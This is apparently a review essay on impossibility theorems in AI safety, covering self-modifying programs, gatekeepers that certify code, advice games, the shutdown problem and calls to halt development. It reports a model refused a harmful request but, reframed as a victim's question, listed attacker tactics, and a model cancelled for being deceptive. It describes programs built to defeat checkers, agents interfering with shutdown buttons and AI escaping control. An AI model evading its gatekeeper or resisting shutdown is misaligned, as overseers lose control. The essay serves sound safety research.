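The main theorem about self-modification concerns a rule by which programs rewrite themselves. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a few technical conditions hold, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the rewrite changes its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

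From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe. The paper's own example contradicts that conclusion. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and a rewrite keeps only the answer to the input 0. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts this is always right. The conclusion holds for some other rewrite rules. Suppose a rewrite makes a program give no answer to the first input for which it would have answered 1, or to any later input. A safe program then stays safe only if it never answers 1, and no algorithm can determine that in general.

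If a system can rewrite everything except Melo and colleagues' filter and counter, each new version still satisfies the judge, so the first premise to fail is that the rule can turn a safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita's broader claim, that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, is therefore wrong. The system must still be kept from altering the filter, which is an engineering problem that no theorem here settles.

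Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot safely supervise the first, because a weaker supervisor can be fooled and an equally powerful one needs a supervisor of its own. But the proof that weaker supervisors can be fooled applies only to those that observe a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. A proof checker is far weaker than the model whose proofs it checks, yet it can check a proof that covers every input, as the loop invariant in the earlier example covered every $n$.

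### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) presents a theorem about a hypothetical AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who can read the code and take as long as necessary. The gatekeeper's rulebooks require every verdict to come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

The kind of rule determines what such evidence can establish. If the rule is never to open a safe, running a program long enough will expose any violation, but no rulebook can certify every program that obeys. If the rule is to answer every request eventually, no rulebook can identify all the programs that obey or all those that don't. A program that has answered every request so far may ignore the next one, and one that hasn't answered yet may just be slow.

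The proof that some safe programs are always left out resembles Gödel's. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and does something unsafe if it finds any. Approval would make the program unsafe, so the rulebook cannot approve it. The search therefore fails, and the program is safe even though the rulebook does not cover it. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program.

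Nobody would miss a program like that if a gatekeeper refused it. Pérez-Acle's most useful idea is that the gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. It needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and it can allow or refuse any other program. The verifier for eBPF, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, already works this way. It admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones.

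Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs. Only 1.6% of those whose status could be settled were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught all of them. But a program written to defeat a checker can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the result, so a checker that is always right about the first $T$ steps must sometimes take about $T$ steps itself. The random sample is therefore weak evidence about programs an AI system might write to get past its gatekeeper.

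### Two sweeping claims of 2025

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that alignment through machine learning is a logical contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for complex behaviour. Yao argues that to teach a safety rule, they would need examples covering every context, which they could produce only if they already knew the whole rule.

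The second step is wrong. A network can learn to recognize cats from a limited set of examples, because its inductive bias lets it generalize to new ones. If the argument worked, it would show that machines cannot learn anything that people cannot fully define. The argument is right that no learner is guaranteed to generalize correctly without assumptions, but the no-free-lunch theorems had already established this.

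Yao adds five mathematical barriers. One is that safe policies have measure zero, so a policy chosen at random is almost certain to be unsafe. This assumes that at least one safety rule depends on context missing from the training data, so the system cannot learn it, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Measure zero also doesn't make safe policies unreachable. For example, the points on a page with equal coordinates form a line with no area, but anyone can pick one by making the coordinates equal.

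Verifying safety is also coNP-complete, which makes it intractable in the worst case if P ≠ NP. But engineers solve many large formulas like those in 3-SAT, which is also hard in the worst case. The demand for near-perfect safety comes from a further assumption that society tolerates less risk as systems become more capable. Yao infers that the acceptable error tends to zero as capability tends to infinity, but no actual system is infinitely capable. A Lean proof of the main theorems, in progress in June 2025, could confirm that they follow from their premises but not that the premises describe real AI systems.

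Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, goes further and claims that every useful neural network must fail catastrophically. The argument starts from the fact that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. Yao argues that most functions are full of catastrophes, points where behaviour changes abruptly, and concludes that because networks can approximate those functions, any useful network "must exhibit dense catastrophic failures".

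The first false premise is that a network must do whatever networks of its kind can do. The same family of networks can also approximate a function that always gives the same harmless answer. Yao tries to show that failure is unavoidable by citing adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network fail. These are a real weakness of current networks, but they don't show that every useful network must have it.

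Yao's mathematics has problems too. Yao relies on a theorem by Hassler Whitney for the claim that almost every smooth function has catastrophes everywhere. But Whitney proved in 1955 that a typical smooth map from one plane to another has singular points only along curves, so most of the plane has none. Singular points can also be harmless. For example, the function that replaces negative numbers with 0, a standard component of neural networks, has a kink at 0, but moving the input across the kink by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01.

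Yao's formula for the share of inputs that are safe also runs the wrong way. For a network of complexity $C$ with inputs in $d$ dimensions, it limits the share that are stable under disturbances of size $\delta$ to

$$K\,e^{-\alpha C/\delta^{d}}.$$

With $d=1$, $K=1$ and $\alpha C=1$, the limit is 14% for disturbances of 0.5 and 0.005% for disturbances of 0.1. But any input that is stable under the larger disturbances is also stable under the smaller ones, so the share should rise as the disturbances shrink. The paper also concludes that any AI able to solve alignment must itself be unaligned, which depends on the same faulty step from "can" to "must". Neither paper's premises support its conclusion.

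### Advice that anyone can read

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked the narrower question of whether an AI system can help well-meaning people without also helping those who want to harm them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused when they asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy, but when they claimed to be the target of a coworker and asked what to expect, it listed tactics that an attacker could use just as well.

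They modelled this as a game in which whatever the defender gains, the attacker loses. The AI gives advice, and three conditions cannot all hold:

- **Maximal helpfulness.** In every game, the advice is enough for the defender to work out her best strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness.** In at least one game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to work out his.
- **No situational awareness.** The AI cannot tell who is asking, so both sides get the same advice and can understand it.

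The theorem also assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can solve systems of linear equations. It covers all such games except special cases with ties.

In these games, each side's best strategy reveals the other's. Suppose a guard can protect either a warehouse or a shop. An attack on the unguarded warehouse causes a loss of 3, and one on the unguarded shop causes a loss of 1. The guard does best to protect the warehouse three-quarters of the time. An attacker who learns this can see that both targets are worth attacking, and will choose the warehouse with the probability $q$ that gives the guard the same average loss either way. Protecting the warehouse loses $1-q$ on average and protecting the shop loses $3q$, so $q$ is 1/4. In a large game, the hard part is finding which options are worth using. Once the advice reveals them, solving linear equations gives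 the probabilities.

The proof assumes nothing unproved, but the result matters only if the attacker could not have found his strategy on his own. That requires some problems solvable in polynomial time to be harder than solving linear equations, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

A second model is about information instead of computing power. A treasure lies in one of two places with equal probability, and the defender and attacker each search one place. Whoever alone picks the right place gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both or neither pick it, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each gets 1/2 on average. If the AI privately tells the defender where the treasure is, she always searches there, and the attacker joins her half the time, so she gets

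$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34.$$

If the AI announces the location publicly, both go there and she is back to 1/2.

Public advice can sometimes help the defender. In another game, some facts matter only to the defender's decision and others only to the attacker's. By publishing the first kind and withholding the second, the AI raises the defender's payoff from 1/2 to 3/4. Public advice can also hurt the defender. In Mattsson and colleagues' example, she may be strong or weak, and the AI announces her strength whenever this would deter an attack. The attacker can then infer from the AI's silence that she is weak. This lowers her average payoff from 2 to −3.5, and she would be better off if the AI had committed to saying nothing.

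Unlike Yao's papers, this one uses the theorem as a list of conditions to vary, as Dardashti recommended for physics, starting with the AI system's lack of situational awareness. Developers can vet users, as some already do for their newest models. The system could ask questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an attacker, or encrypt its advice so that only the defender can read it. Attackers may learn to imitate defenders, so these measures work only to the extent that the system can verify what people tell it. Developers could also make the advice less precise for everyone, though competition discourages this.

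The main weakness is the assumption that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Mattsson and colleagues made this assumption to give helpfulness and harm exact meanings, not because they think most real conflicts are like this. Advice to install a software update, for example, may protect a defender without telling an attacker anything new.

Researchers have proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that a filter much weaker than the model it protects cannot catch every harmful prompt.

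So far these theorems have redirected little research. Program verification researchers had given up on a perfect checker for all programs decades before Alfonseca and colleagues applied the halting problem to superintelligence. Companies were already vetting users before Mattsson and colleagues explained why they might have to. In the games Mattsson and colleagues studied, no published advice can always give defenders enough information while sometimes giving equally capable attackers too little.

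## Whether alignment is formal enough for impossibility theorems to redirect it

The theorems against alignment in general have changed little research so far. One explanation is that alignment is too vague for any theorem to change it:

1. A theorem can redirect a field only if researchers share an exact statement of the problem. Otherwise anyone can reply that the theorem is about some other problem.
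2. Alignment researchers share no such statement.
3. So impossibility theorems cannot redirect alignment, at least for now.

An impossibility theorem can redirect a field that has no agreed definition of its goal, as long as somebody has stated an important part of that goal exactly. Nobody agreed on a definition of fairness in 2016, yet the fairness theorems changed what researchers worked on. Kleinberg and Chouldechova needed only a few exact candidates, such as calibration and equal error rates, that people were unwilling to give up. Hilbert never fully defined finitary reasoning either, which delayed but did not prevent agreement about what Gödel's second theorem ruled out. In alignment, some parts of the goal have been stated exactly and others have not.

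### Lynch's standards

In her 1989 talk on impossibility proofs, Lynch said that a problem statement should be precise and simple, and should describe the problem separately from the methods allowed. It should also be "tight", meaning that it could serve as a contract between the person who orders a system and the person who builds it, and so asks for neither too little nor too much.

Her opening example is mutual exclusion, in which several programs share something that only one may use at a time, such as a printer. Dijkstra and others had published a series of algorithms for this, but each seemed to solve a slightly different problem. In 1976 Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard set out to prove that two programs cannot take turns fairly if they communicate only through a memory cell with two possible values. They first had to define what counts as a solution, which was harder than the proof.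 The definition had to keep the algorithm from controlling who may ask for the printer, or it could succeed trivially by letting nobody ask. It also had to assume that programs give the printer back, because otherwise every algorithm would trivially fail.

The shutdown problem meets these standards fairly well. It requires that an agent not prevent people from pressing the button. This closes the same loophole, since an agent could otherwise obey every shutdown command by making sure that none arrives. Thornley's premises concern an agent's preferences and leave open how it is built or trained. The weak point is what counts as interfering with the button. In the theorems, interference is one of the agent's options, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a real system could interfere.

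Armstrong and Mindermann pose the even simpler problem of finding an agent's reward function from its policy, by any method. This problem is less convincing as a specification of what an AI system should do for its users, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that users need the system to recover their reward function at all.

For advice that is helpful but not harmful, Mattsson and colleagues found exact definitions only by assuming that one side's gain is the other's loss. One of their own examples illustrates the difficulty outside such games. A defender can guess which of two equally likely situations she is in, or decline to guess, while an attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. Her payoffs are:

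| Defender | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2 | 4 |
| Declines to guess | 1 | 3 |
| Guesses wrongly | −10 | −10 |

The attacker does best with L if she guesses correctly and with R if she declines. Without advice she declines, the attacker chooses R, and she gets 3. If an AI system privately tells her which situation she is in, then whatever the attacker does, guessing earns her 1 more than declining. But the attacker knows she has this adviser and switches to L, so she gets only 2. The system therefore counts as helpful if we compare following its advice with ignoring it, but as harmful if we compare having the system with not having it. When the two sides' interests are strictly opposed, private information never hurts the person who receives it, so this conflict between definitions does not arise.

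Alignment as a whole is much less formal. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, separates three difficulties: deciding whose values or intentions count, finding out what people want and what an action will lead to, and coping with values that change, partly under the influence of AI itself. Judging a system by its results doesn't avoid these difficulties. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000. Everyone might have called the system aligned, but if transformers later did severe harm, a standard based on results would make it misaligned in retrospect. Großmann therefore wants to set the target beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time.

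Even the concept of an agent is unsettled. Conitzer's slides, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, list discussion questions from a December 2025 workshop, including whether agency is a good way to think about AI in the abstract and what the word means. Conitzer also worked on the theorem on advice.

Alignment as a whole has no exact problem statement, but several of its parts do. The theorems about shutdown and learning values redirected some research within a few years, while the theorems about alignment in general redirected hardly any. This fits the idea that exact problem statements help theorems redirect research, but there are few cases, and a small group of specialists is easier to redirect than a whole field.

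### Definitions that come out of proofs

Lynch's talk also supports the opposite view, that researchers arrive at exact problem statements by attempting impossibility proofs. She doubted that a field with algorithms but no impossibility results would ever develop clean problem statements. A program can run even if its author leaves an assumption unstated, but a proof that no program can solve a problem has to state every assumption, because a single missing one may let a program through.

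Lynch and two colleagues studied how to deliver messages reliably over a connection that loses packets. They proved it impossible with a limited supply of packet labels if the number of packets needed per message, in the best case, stays below some limit. Network engineers found the result natural, almost folk wisdom, but Lynch doubted that any of them would have thought of the best-case condition. It looked like a technicality, and her group was trying to remove it when other researchers found an algorithm that works when the condition doesn't hold. The algorithm is useless in practice because it needs more and more packets for each new message, but it proved that the theorem needs the condition.

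In 2015 Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for a corrigible agent, and in 2024 Thornley turned part of the problem into premises that researchers can drop one at a time. Progress has been slower on the larger question of whether safe AI is possible at all. In 2006 Yudkowsky described what a proof of impossibility would have to establish, such as that no system can modify itself many times while keeping its total probability of failure low. The Löbian obstacle is an exact version of one part of this, but most of the rest still lacks definitions that a proof could use.

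Researchers risk choosing definitions because they can prove something about them. Lynch accepted that theorists can't prove much directly about a complicated operating system and have to extract simple prototype problems from it. Consensus was a good prototype because real databases had to solve it. It is not yet clear that a shutdown button is as good a prototype for the control of advanced AI.

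Alignment researchers can also borrow methods of argument from theoretical computer science, such as proving a result for the easiest version of a problem. This method partly answers critics' objection that people have no fixed values for an AI system to aim at. A fixed target is a special case of a moving one, so if no method can reliably hit every fixed target, none can reliably hit every moving one. But some moving targets are easier to hit than fixed ones. If people's values drift toward whatever an AI system does, one form of what Großmann calls performative target shift, the system could end up satisfying them without having learned what they originally wanted.

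Another borrowed method is smoothed analysis. The simplex algorithm, a standard tool for planning problems with linear constraints, takes exponentially long on its worst inputs but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that slight random changes make even the worst inputs easy on average. Researchers could similarly ask whether the failure in a worst-case theorem on AI would survive a small change to the system or its input. If it would not, that would be reassuring about accidents but not about attackers, who choose their inputs deliberately.

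These methods seemed especially attractive when there were no capable AI systems to experiment on. Researchers can now test such systems directly, but they cannot test more capable systems that have not been built yet.

### Risk management, a checklist and a call to stop

People draw very different practical conclusions from negative results. Großmann uses worst-case theorems to argue that safety requires continuous risk management rather than a one-time solution. For example, checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete. Großmann grants that such theorems leave room for success with restricted systems, but considers the worst case the right standard for anyone who wants a general guarantee.

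Two of Großmann's other arguments do not need a theorem. The first is that rare failures add up over many uses. The second is that parts that each work properly can produce bad results together. In one study of predictive policing, sending more officers to an area led them to record more crime there, which led the software to send still more, even though the officers recorded crime accurately wherever they went. Großmann therefore recommends watching the effects of AI after its release, repeatedly reconsidering which uses to restrict, and making institutions more resilient. These recommendations are sensible, and the two arguments would support them even if verification were easy. The phrase "neither solvable" in the title goes further than the theorems justify, since Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified alignment problems can be solved.

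*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of how benchmark scores and reward signals diverge from what they are meant to measure. Its "Alignment Trilemma" lists three aims: improving the measured objective, making sure it represents the real target, and keeping the improvement under new conditions. The CAP theorem inspired the format, but the paper presents the trilemma as "an engineering checklist, not as an impossibility result", because a method may improve on all three.

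Their notation makes clear what a theorem would require. They write the gap between a policy $\pi$ and the target as

$$\mathcal{G}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{target}}}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U],$$

where $U$ measures how well behaviour meets the real target and $\pi_{\text{target}}$ is a hypothetical policy that does well by it. Nobody can observe $U$ directly, so no benchmark score is enough to calculate the gap. A proof that the three aims conflict would need exact definitions of all three, including how well the measured objective represents $U$.

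The most drastic conclusion is that people should stop building such systems if nobody can control them. Supporters compare safety research to the search for a perpetual motion machine, whose inventors kept improving their designs for centuries although the goal was impossible. They want some safety research money spent on finding out whether the control problem can be solved. Their call to stop goes further than MIRI's position, which Großmann criticizes, that development should stop until researchers solve alignment. MIRI's halt would be permanent if alignment is unsolvable.

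Investigating both possibilities is good advice. Lynch estimated that her own guesses about whether a problem was solvable had been wrong about half the time, so she recommended alternating between looking for a solution and trying to prove that none exists. But existing theorems don't support a permanent halt. A particular system isn't dangerous just because no checker is right about every program. The case for a halt requires a proof that no design can keep the probability of catastrophe acceptably low, and none of the theorems described earlier comes close to proving this. Supporters of a halt can answer that nobody has proved control possible either, and that the burden of proof should fall on the builders. That is a serious argument for caution, but it rests on what is at stake and would be just as strong if no impossibility theorem existed.

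### Russell's warning and a cancelled model

In autumn 2026, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported on an interview with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. His claim was narrower than the headline, according to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He said developers cannot build machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what people want. He also regretted having introduced the term "value alignment" in 2014, and rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

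In this account, Russell relied on the difficulty of turning human wishes into a mathematical goal, not on a theorem. He had helped develop the off-switch game, so he had already given up the premise that designers must specify the goal exactly.

Russell also called for governments to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft. In a January interview, Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he had acknowledged that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define for AI. Certification needs an exact statement of what a developer must show, much as a proof needs an exact statement of the theorem. A regulator could still start with narrower properties than safety, as people who verify software have done.

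The Information's interview was prompted by OpenAI's decision to scrap the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI based that decision on tests showing that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways, not on an impossibility theorem. The vetting of users also came before the theorem on advice. Two cases are too few to show how much such theorems influence the companies' safety rules.

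### Less time and costlier mistakes

Earlier fields usually had time to wait for a workaround. Neural-network researchers took 17 years to find one after *Perceptrons*. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI declines to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and says it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. On that estimate, a 17-year delay would use up nearly all the time available. AI may shorten such delays, as it did in 2026 by producing proofs that people had failed to find for decades, but it also shortens the time until researchers need the workaround.

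The harm from using a system before anyone has a workaround also differs. Engineers ran databases whose commit protocols could not do everything the engineers believed they could, but when records disagreed, someone could often correct them later. Mistakes in court were worse because a wrongly detained person cannot get the time back, but courts could still stop using a score. If an AI system escapes human control, there may be no chance to correct anything. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the probability that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. Even if that figure is too high, deploying first and looking for a workaround later is a much worse plan for AI than it was for databases.

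Both differences weaken the analogy with earlier fields, but as soon as a theorem is proved, developers know which guarantee not to claim. They should not promise a monitor that stops every harmful program and never blocks a harmless one, or a method that learns people's values from behaviour without any assumption about how they choose. They can promise something narrower, such as a monitor that may raise false alarms, and state the assumptions. This makes their claims more accurate but does not make their systems safer. A developer could also misuse a theorem as an excuse for offering no guarantee when a limited one like seL4's was possible.
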